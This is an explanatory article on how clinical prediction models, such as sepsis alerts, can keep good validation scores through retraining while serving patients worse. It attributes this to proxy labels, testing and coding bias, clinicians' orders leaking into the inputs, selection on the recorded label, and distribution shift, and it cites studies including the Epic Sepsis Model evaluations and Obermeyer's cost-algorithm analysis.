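# Why continuously retrained clinical models can pass validation and still get worse for patients

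## How clinical models are trained, validated and updated

A clinical prediction model is software that uses facts about a patient to estimate a risk, such as the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours or of readmission within a month. Developers build these models from the records of past patients and test them on other past patients before a hospital starts using them. As patients, treatments and record systems change, the models become outdated, and someone refits them on newer records.

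A hospital can retrain its model every quarter, run the same validation with the same good score each time, and still end up with a tool that serves patients worse than the original did. This can happen without any cheating or arithmetic errors. Validation compares the model's predictions with database entries, which are only what somebody wrote down about the patients. If those entries come to describe the patients less accurately, the score can hold steady while care gets worse.

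### From records to alerts

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions a year and a model for predicting sepsis. The model's target, meaning the clinical fact its developers want to predict, is whether a patient really has sepsis. The hospital's database does not record this directly. It contains blood pressures, laboratory results, drug orders, nurses' notes and the billing codes that staff assign after discharge.

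Developers turn this material into a table, with one row per admission or per hour of an admission. Most columns are features, the inputs the model will have when it makes a prediction, such as age, latest temperature, and the change in heart rate over six hours. One column is the recorded label, the entry that training and validation treat as the truth. For example, it might be 1 if a sepsis code appears in the discharge file and 0 if it doesn't. The recorded label is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the target, and somebody has to choose it before any model exists. Developers also need to check when each feature is recorded, since one that staff fill in only after the diagnosis reveals the answer to the model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) warn in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that moving from retrospective data to a live record system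 can change a model's performance because the inputs map differently and data arrive at different times.

Fitting comes next. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. In logistic regression, one of the plainest types, the formula multiplies each feature x by a weight b, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

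Fitting searches for the weights that give the smallest average loss on the training rows. For a patient with predicted risk p, the usual loss is −log p if the recorded label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Other model types use other formulas (a random forest averages many decision trees), but they are also fitted to the recorded label rather than to the target it stands in for.

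The fitted model gives every patient a score. Nurses need to know which patients to check, so the hospital picks a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The hospital chooses the threshold separately from fitting the model, based on staff workload and harm to patients, and a threshold that suited one version of the model may not suit the next.

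To validate a model, developers hold back some patients from the training data and compare the model's predictions for them with their recorded labels. These patients can be a random sample or, for a harder test, come from a later period or another hospital. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that validation is often done only once, and that calling a model "validated" may leave the false impression that it needs no more testing.

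### What a validation report measures

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients truly have sepsis, and that the threshold sorts them like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No sepsis | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis whom it flags, here 900 of 9,000, or 10%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 800 of 1,700, or 47%.

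Nurses on the ward notice the model's precision, which depends on how common the disease is. If only 500 patients had sepsis and the sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, the model would send 1,350 alerts, of which 400, about 30%, would be correct. The invented model also performs better than one widely used in US hospitals. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that fired alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. The invented model flags nearly the same share of patients but misses 20% of those with sepsis.

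All of these figures are calculated at one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented hospital has nine million pairs of a septic and a non-septic patient, and an AUROC of 0.92 means the model ranks about 8.3 million of them correctly. AUROC is a popular headline number because it summarizes a lot in one figure, but it leaves out what happens at the bedside. A model with exactly the results in the table above could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, depending on how it ranks patients within each side of the threshold.

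Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often events occur. If the model gives 500 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 100 of them should have it. Halving every score would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but it would make the predicted risks far too low, and many alerts would never fire.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) simulated something close to this in *AEGIS*. They built a set of automatic checks for updated medical AI, then retrained a sepsis model ten times on intensive-care records, some deliberately distorted, and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients. In the last round they added 25,000 corrupted records. Sensitivity fell from its initial 0.72 to 0.43, while AUROC fell only from 0.922 to 0.912. Specificity rose to 0.999, so the model probably still ranked patients in mostly the same order but gave them lower scores,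 leaving more septic patients below the threshold. In a hypothetical hospital, the final version would catch 428 septic patients a year, compared with 723 for the first.

The checks rejected this version because they included a floor for sensitivity. AUROC alone would have shown almost nothing. One round earlier, the checks had approved a version with a false positive rate of 14.4%, up from 6.7% at the start. In the invented hospital, that increase raises the number of false alarms from 603 to 1,296. That version also caught more cases (sensitivity 0.82), so whether it was worse depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Afdideh and colleagues designed the distortions to trigger particular decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a collapse happens in hospitals.

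Davis and colleagues tracked two models running live at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For VSAIL, a random forest that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days, they measured the number needed to screen, which is one divided by the precision. Its monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 after February 2021, when the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patient, it stayed near 22. For LACE+, a logistic regression for readmission, they measured calibration as the ratio of observed to expected readmissions. The ratio may have begun to fall in the last year, which they point out could mean worsening calibration or better care.

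The usual metrics don't measure whether patients do better. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025. They could link 34 of the devices to a registered trial, and 3 to a trial whose main outcome was something like death or major illness. They classed sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as surrogate endpoints. The search relied on trial numbers in FDA summaries and on automated literature queries, so it may have missed studies. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, about 98% would still not have been. For nearly all the devices, the evidence that they work is that their output agrees with a recorded label or some other stand-in. Most of the devices (78%) are for radiology, however, not bedside risk prediction.

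### Locked, periodically retrained and continuously learning models

A locked model keeps the same parameters after release, so the same inputs always give the same score. A periodically retrained model is locked between updates: at intervals, or when monitoring turns up a problem, somebody refits it on newer records, tests the new version and swaps it in. A continuously learning model changes its own parameters as data arrive. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Jenkins and colleagues call a model "dynamic" if it updates over calendar time as data on new patients arrive. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the word for models that staff monitor all the time but update in separate steps.)

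Clinical models go out of date, which is a strong reason to update them. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in heart surgery, quickly became outdated because surgical results were improving fast, and its successor came 13 years after the original. QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, is updated every year. Jenkins and colleagues point out that even a newly refitted model lags behind. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window of training data, the model is calibrated to the middle of that window rather than to the present.

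Updating a model can also create problems. After an update, the model can give a different diagnosis for a patient who is clinically identical to an earlier one, and Hatherley stresses that the newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. Continuous learning also complicates validation. Jenkins and colleagues note that if a model changes with every patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient. They propose validating the updating system as a whole rather than each version.

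Most authorised devices appear to be locked. Afdideh and colleagues, writing when the FDA's list had passed 1,500 devices, describe marketed products as "generally locked". This is specialist judgement, but the available counts support it. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked for devices with a plan, approved in advance by the FDA, that lets the maker make specified changes without a new application. They found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share of devices that makers retrain may be different, because a plan may cover other kinds of change, a maker may never use it, and a maker without one can still retrain and apply again. Still, the low figure suggests that frequent retraining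 of authorised products is unusual.

Even where a plan exists, the product can remain locked between versions. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one example, Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs. Its makers retrained it under such a plan, and the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity endpoints set for the original.

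Other jurisdictions appear similarly cautious. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paperwork and cost of reassessment in the European Union often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. China's regulator requires a locked algorithm and does not allow adaptive learning in devices in clinical use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

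These counts and rules concern products on the market. Hospitals also build their own models, as Vanderbilt did with VSAIL, but there is less evidence on those, and it is older. Jenkins and colleagues wrote in 2021 that health care rarely used dynamic models, and Davis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it still relied mostly on static models that needed periodic updates.

A clinical model that retrains itself every night is still mostly a prospect, and periodic retraining is the realistic case. But a model that a team refits every year on records from its own period of use goes through the same loop as one that learns every night, only more slowly and with more chances for someone to check it.

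### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general name for the problem with proxies, which is that a measure people optimise tends to lose its link to what it was supposed to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, argued that statistical regularities "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

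- **Regressional:** selecting on a proxy also selects on its error, so the patients with the highest lactate readings (a blood marker of poor circulation) are on average less ill than the readings suggest, because some of the readings are high by accident.
- **Extremal:** a relationship from the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes, as when more blood tests mean sicker patients on most wards, but the very top of the ranking consists of transplant patients on a fixed testing schedule.
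- **Causal:** acting on the proxy does nothing for the target, as when paracetamol brings down a fever, and with it a risk score that relies on temperature, while the infection carries on.
- **Adversarial:** people with aims of their own work on the proxy, as when a sepsis code pays better than a code for a simple infection and coders start to favour it.

The regressional variant has a simple formula. Let V be the target, for instance how ill a patient is compared with the average, and let the proxy be U = V + noise, where V and the noise are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Because the noise is independent of V, the covariance of U and V is just var(V), and the best guess of V from U is a straight line with slope cov(U, V) / var(U). Hence

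E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(noise))

If var(V) is 4 and var(noise) is 1, patients whose reading U is 5 points above the mean have a true value V that averages 4 points above it. If charting gets sloppier and var(noise) rises to 4, the same reading corresponds to an average V only 2.5 points above the mean. Validation against U would miss this change because it doesn't measure V.

The formula also limits what this mechanism can explain. Because the expected V still rises with u, picking the patient or model version with the highest proxy value remains the best choice on average, even though V will tend to fall short of what the proxy indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but under these assumptions it cannot make things worse.

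The assumption of a normal distribution matters a great deal here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is enormous. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make the strong form more likely. Many errors in clinical records could produce long tails, such as a misplaced decimal point, a monitor left running on an empty bed, or a template that fills in the same diagnosis for everybody. Whether they are frequent enough to matter has to be checked in each database. Well-behaved noise cannot explain outright decline in a retrained model, so the explanation has to come from labels with systematic gaps, changed circumstances,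 and actions that alter the record.

### Four conditions for trusting a validation score

For a continuously retrained model, a good score on past records is evidence of how well it will work for future patients only if four conditions hold.

1. The recorded label matches the target. If the billing codes leave out 300 of the invented hospital's 1,000 septic patients, a model can agree with the codes perfectly and raise no alert for any of the 300. Retraining on more of the same codes won't help them.

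2. Future patients resemble past ones, in their illnesses, their treatment and the way staff record both. A difference between the data that a model learned from and the data it now meets is called distribution shift, and it is the one problem of the four that retraining directly addresses.

3. The model has not altered the recorded outcomes. If an alert brings antibiotics early and the patient never deteriorates, the record may look like a false alarm. This is feedback, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, keep apart from Goodhart's law on the ground that nobody has to manipulate anything for it to occur. Records from before the model went live are free of it. Newer ones, the ones that retraining draws on, are not.

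4. The test data are fresh, meaning that nobody has already used them to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries twenty equally good versions on the same 2,000 patients and keeps the winner. The winner's score will be too high, because the team has selected for luck with those 2,000 patients, and next year's patients will not bring the same luck.

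## Labels that stand in for disease

A model can be accurate about its recorded label and wrong about its target even if nothing changes over time. Whether a patient gets a positive label depends on whether they have the condition and on whether staff record it. Recording therefore works like a diagnostic test, with a sensitivity and a specificity of its own. Let x stand for a patient's features. Then s(x) is the share of true cases with those features that get a positive label, and c(x) is the share of non-cases that get a negative one. A positive label can come from a true case that somebody recorded or from a non-case that somebody labelled by mistake, so

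P(recorded | x) = P(true | x) · s(x) + (1 − P(true | x)) · (1 − c(x))

A well-fitted model estimates the left-hand side. Clinicians want P(true | x).

The difference does limited harm if s and c are the same for all patients. The right-hand side is then (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) · P(true | x), which rises linearly with the true risk as long as s + c is greater than 1. With s = 0.7 and c = 0.99, for example, a true risk of 10% becomes a recorded risk of 7.9%, and 20% becomes 14.8%. Patients at higher risk still rank higher, and anyone who knows s and c can convert the predictions back to true risks. The harm is greater when s or c depends on x, because the model then learns how staff record patients as well as how ill the patients are.

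Suppose the invented hospital's 10,000 patients are split evenly between two groups of wards, A and B, with 500 septic patients in each. Doctors in group A write careful notes, and coders record 90% of the sepsis cases there, compared with 60% in group B. No patient without sepsis gets a sepsis code. For simplicity, the model's only feature is the patient's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
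| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded cases | 450 | 300 |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted risk | 9% | 6% |

The model is perfectly calibrated to the codes. With an alert threshold of 8%, it flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B, where 500 septic patients go without an alert. Validation on held-out patients shows no fault, even if the team checks each group separately, because the codes in the test data have the same gap. The AUROC against the codes is 0.55, slightly better than guessing. Against true sepsis it is exactly 0.5, so everything the model seems to have learned about sepsis is really about note-taking. (A real model has many more features, so the effect would be a tilt in its scores rather than a clean split.)

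Real recording processes can miss many cases. HealthDay's *EHR-Based Definition of Pediatric Sepsis Demonstrates Strong Validity* (2026) describes a definition of childhood sepsis that Chanu Rhee and colleagues built from routine clinical data. They reviewed the charts of 581 high-risk cases at three hospitals and put the definition's sensitivity at 69.9% and its specificity at 93.1%. The definition labelled 1.3% of 3.9 million hospitalisations as sepsis. If it had wrongly labelled 6.9% of all the children without sepsis, as it did in the high-risk group, that share would have been about five times higher. Mistaken labels must therefore be much rarer among ordinary admissions than among high-risk ones, so c does depend on x.

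### Cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The software uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients whose predicted costs are above the 97th percentile qualify for this extra care automatically, and doctors get a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

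The software works as a predictor of cost. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147, and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Validating the software against costs would not have revealed a problem. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

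The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, and lower trust in the health system. Costs under-record these patients' need, just as the codes under-record sepsis in group B. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

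They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and looked at who scored in each model's top 3% in a held-out third of the sample.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
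| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that best identified high-cost patients was the worst at identifying patients with the most illness. Doctors' reviews did little to correct this in the live programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of the original score, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been picked.

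The count of chronic conditions is also a recorded label, because it comes from diagnosis codes, which patients get only by seeing a doctor. If doctors diagnose Black patients less completely, the true gap in illness is wider than the measured one. Laboratory results support the main finding, since Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure at the same score, but these results also exist only for patients who were tested.

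### Outcomes known only for tested patients

Nobody will know that a patient has a raised white blood cell count unless a doctor orders the test, as Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data*. Doctors test sicker patients more. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' fitness scale, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had about five times as many such days as the healthy patients in class 1.

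Hospitals also differ in how much they test. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares admissions at SickKids, a children's hospital, with paediatric admissions at Stanford. Age, sex, deaths in hospital and median length of stay were similar, but SickKids ran significantly fewer of every test in the study. A label built from laboratory results would probably differ in sensitivity between the two hospitals even if the children were equally ill.

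Developers have to decide how to handle untested patients. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the database, and 100 of them have a bloodstream infection. Doctors can see signs that nobody charted, such as grey skin or mild confusion, which help them choose 200 higher-risk patients for a blood culture. The cultures, which we assume make no errors, find 60 infections. The other 40 are among the 800 untested patients.

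If the developers count untested patients as uninfected, the model learns a risk of 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If they drop the untested patients, it learns 60 in 200, or 30%. The true risk is 10%. Either figure will match the held-out data if the developers prepare the test set in the same way as the training set.

Dropping the untested patients would be correct only if doctors' testing decisions depended solely on features in the database. The 200 tested patients would then be a random draw from the 1,000, with about 20 infections among them, and the model would learn 10%. But nobody can confirm this from the records alone, because that would require results for the untested patients. Counting the untested as uninfected fits the formula above, with s(x) equal to 0.6. If doctors test one group less readily than another, s(x) differs between the groups, and the model will rank the less-tested group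 too low.

Payment can also change who gets a label. Agniel and colleagues mention a study in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses. Depression itself probably didn't rise that much.

### Inputs that reveal what clinicians suspect

Doctors' decisions about testing also enter the model through its inputs. Agniel and colleagues used the records of all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals over one year to predict who would be alive three years later. For each type of laboratory test, they compared models that used the result with models that used only the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test). Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result for 118 of 174 tests.

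Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered at 4 am is a bad sign whatever the result. Agniel and colleagues object to calling such effects noise because they carry information about the patient.

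They have a point about research on survival, but a bedside alert is meant to give clinicians information they don't yet have. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and the order raises the patient's score, the alert reflects what the doctor already suspected. It will also look accurate in validation, because doctors are often right.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original version of the Epic Sepsis Model for this problem. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, and the hospital set the alert threshold at 6 out of 100. They took each patient's highest score within each of three time windows. The narrowest window ended when the patient met the formal criteria for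 sepsis or when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, whichever came first.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Researchers testing whether a model predicts sepsis in advance normally use the middle window. But in 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four items before the criteria were met, which means many of the "advance" predictions came after clinicians had already acted. Without those predictions, the model did no better than chance.

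Part of the drop may come from having less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues grouped patients by the number of orders available, and the model still did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap shrank as the number of orders grew. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but by less, from 0.60 to 0.51.

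The test is also harsh, because a lactate order does not prove that anyone suspected sepsis, so the narrowest window may exclude some useful predictions. The method could even help explain why the figure is below 0.5. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours into the stay, while those without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, and a longer window gives a patient more chances to reach a high score. So 0.47 probably understates the model's performance a little, but correcting for these problems seems unlikely to bring the figure close to 0.87.

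Epic disagreed with the conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings, with different workflows, and published on its benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, since an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion might still prompt the rest of the team to act. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

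### Newer versions of the Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* says this version replaced a regression with fixed weights with an ensemble of decision trees that Epic's customers can train on local data. Its label is Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ dysfunction. Epic's earlier definition relied on billing codes alone. A member of the team that tested the first version called that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

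*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that the new version of Epic's model beat the old one at every site and every threshold, and that it also did better on predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. According to a summary of the study on Synapse, a research aggregator, performance varied widely between the four health systems, precision was low and the alert burden was high. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the label. The new version's inputs still include medications and procedures, so clinicians' suspicions can still influence its predictions.

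The Sepsis-3 label also lags behind clinicians' decisions to treat. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes from eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 perfectly, six hours in advance, would therefore alert them, on average, about an hour after they would have started antibiotics. Clinicians reading vignettes in a sepsis survey may suspect sepsis sooner than clinicians on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

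Two other recent results are less favourable to Epic. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled 22 external validations of the company's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports. Few evaluations of the second version were available, so the average probably describes mostly the first. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's separate model for children detected only 36% of 189 sepsis cases in 166,943 emergency visits, and that only 3% of its alerts were correct. Low precision is hard to avoid when only about one visit in 880 involves sepsis, so the missed cases seem the more serious failing.

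### Why picking the best score makes the gap matter more

Developers usually try many combinations of features and settings and keep the model with the best validation score. They can make this choice again each time they retrain.

Two hypothetical candidate models make predictions for the same two groups of wards. One predicts a 10% risk for everyone, which matches the true rate of sepsis. The other predicts 9% for group A and 6% for group B, which matches the rates of sepsis codes. Their scores on the log loss from the previous section, where lower is better, are as follows.

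| Candidate | Average loss on recorded codes | Average loss on true sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for everybody | 0.270 | 0.325 |
| 9% for group A, 6% for group B | 0.265 | 0.331 |

The team sees only the middle column and picks the wrong model. This error is systematic, because the average log loss is lowest when the predictions equal P(recorded | x). A wider search will therefore tend to get closer to that probability and favour any feature that helps predict how staff record patients. Testing on new patients would expose a model that had won by chance, but not one that had won by predicting coding habits, because the new patients' records are coded in the same way.

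The problem probably grows as models mature. A candidate model's score on the recorded label depends on how well it predicts the disease and how well it predicts mismatches between the label and the disease. Early on, candidates differ a lot in how well they predict the disease, so the highest score usually belongs to a better model. Once they all predict the disease about equally well, small differences in predicting the mismatches can decide which one is selected.

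The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses 66 features derived from 900 candidate variables, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Having so many candidates creates many opportunities for a feature to exploit a gap between the label and the disease, although these counts don't show that any of the 66 does.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking in real data too. The original Epic model scored higher than the simple comparison model on predictions made before the sepsis criteria were met (0.62 vs. 0.60), but lower on predictions made before treatment (0.47 vs. 0.51). Kamran and colleagues weren't trying to choose a model, and neither of these would be useful before treatment. But a team that chose between them with the standard test would have picked the Epic model, which relied more on clinicians' orders.

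### The case for proxies

Nobody can measure true sepsis or true need in millions of patients. Training a model takes many examples, and recorded labels are plentiful and easy to obtain. Rhee and colleagues automatically applied their definition of childhood sepsis to 3.9 million hospitalisations and reviewed 581 charts, about one for every 6,700 hospitalisations.

Proxies are also often well correlated with the target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since sicker patients cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The researchers' own three models each predicted all of the outcomes reasonably well.

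Labels can be accurate on average and still contain important errors. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared raw hospital records with a carefully curated pneumonia dataset. A simple search of the records nearly matched the curated dataset, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the death rate. For a prediction model, it matters which patients the errors affect. If staff miss 30% of cases at random, the model needs more data and some recalibration. But if they miss 10% in one group and 40% in another, the model will rank patients' risk in the wrong order however much data it gets.

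### Repairing the label and the test

Changing the label can greatly reduce racial bias. The maker of the cost-prediction software repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

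Developers can compare candidate labels before they build the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for doing this on small samples, and tests it on the cost example with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The paper reports that AEquity identified the least biased of the three labels. But the method can only choose among labels that somebody has already thought of, so a hospital whose options all depend on the same incomplete notes would need new data.

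Chart review can help estimate how many cases the codes miss. In the two-group example, doctors could read 500 randomly chosen charts without a sepsis code from each group. They would expect to find five or six missed cases in group A and about 21 in group B. From those counts, the team could estimate that coders pick up about 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. Dividing each prediction by its own group's figure would bring both back to 10%. Reading a thousand charts is a lot of work, but far less than relabelling the whole database.

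Reviewers can only use what is in the chart, though, and the charts of the 40 infected patients whom nobody tested may show no sign of infection. To learn about them, a hospital would have to test some patients whom doctors would not normally test, which costs money and can be hard to justify if the test is invasive. Hripcsak and colleagues found that restricting their study to a narrower set of patients improved the results, but warned that such a set might have its own biases, which would be hard to estimate.

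None of this stops clinicians' suspicion from leaking into the model's inputs, because a model can be right about true sepsis and still be too late. To deal with that, the team has to score the model only on predictions made before clinicians acted, as Kamran and colleagues did, and use the same window when choosing between versions. Removing orders and treatments from the inputs may help, but it also discards information. The comparison model in that study had no such inputs, and it too performed close to chance before treatment.

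Developers have started to advertise early detection. In May 2026 the FDA approved a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University that, according to its developers, detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats the university's claim that the tool has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. That figure comes from the developers, and death rates can fall for other reasons after a hospital adopts a new tool.

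## Changes in patients, practice and records

The gap between a recorded label and the disease can also change over time, as can the patients and their treatment. Whether retraining helps depends on what has changed. (A deployed model can alter the records too, as in the simulations that I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes, but the changes here would happen without it.)

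### Three kinds of shift

As before, x stands for a patient's features. Let y be the outcome, 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the invented hospital takes over the patients of a nearby geriatric unit. Its patients are now older, but an 85-year-old with a given set of readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. If the model's predictions were right for each kind of patient, they still are. But more patients will score above the threshold, and the model may do badly on kinds of patients who were rare in its training data.

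In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Sepsis might fall from 10% to 5% of patients after a vaccination campaign, while the patients who do get it look just like earlier ones. We can correct a prediction p by multiplying its odds, p / (1 − p), by the new overall odds of sepsis divided by the old ones. In this example, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 10.6%.

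In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same features imply a different risk. This happened to EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk model, when patients of the same age and with the same illnesses became less likely to die.

The usual metrics respond differently to these changes. The table assumes that the recorded label keeps its meaning and the threshold stays fixed.

| What changes | AUROC | Calibration | Precision |
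|---|---|---|---|
| More high-risk patients, each with the same risk as before | Can rise or fall | Holds | Usually rises |
| The disease becomes more common, but cases look the same | Holds | Predictions too low | Rises |
| The same features imply a higher risk for everyone | Often barely moves | Predictions too low | Rises |
| The same features imply a higher risk for some and a lower risk for others | Usually falls | Wrong for both groups, though the average may look right | Can rise or fall |

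In the second and third rows, precision improves while the predicted risks get worse. A team that tracked only precision would think the model was getting better.

Real events usually combine several of these changes. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model as COVID-19 reached four health systems. The model flagged 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so healthier patients were missing from the total. The cancellations alone would raise the share of patients flagged but not the number, which rose by 43%, so the hospitals must also have had more patients with high scores.

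Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether patients with a given score also became more or less likely to have sepsis. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Even accurate alerts might have prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

### Why AUROC can miss a decline

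An error that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change AUROC. For example, if an outdated model's predictions at the invented hospital were all a third too low, correcting them would leave its AUROC the same.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Observed risk | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4% | 6% | 360 |
| 3,000 | 12% | 18% | 540 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% | 600 |
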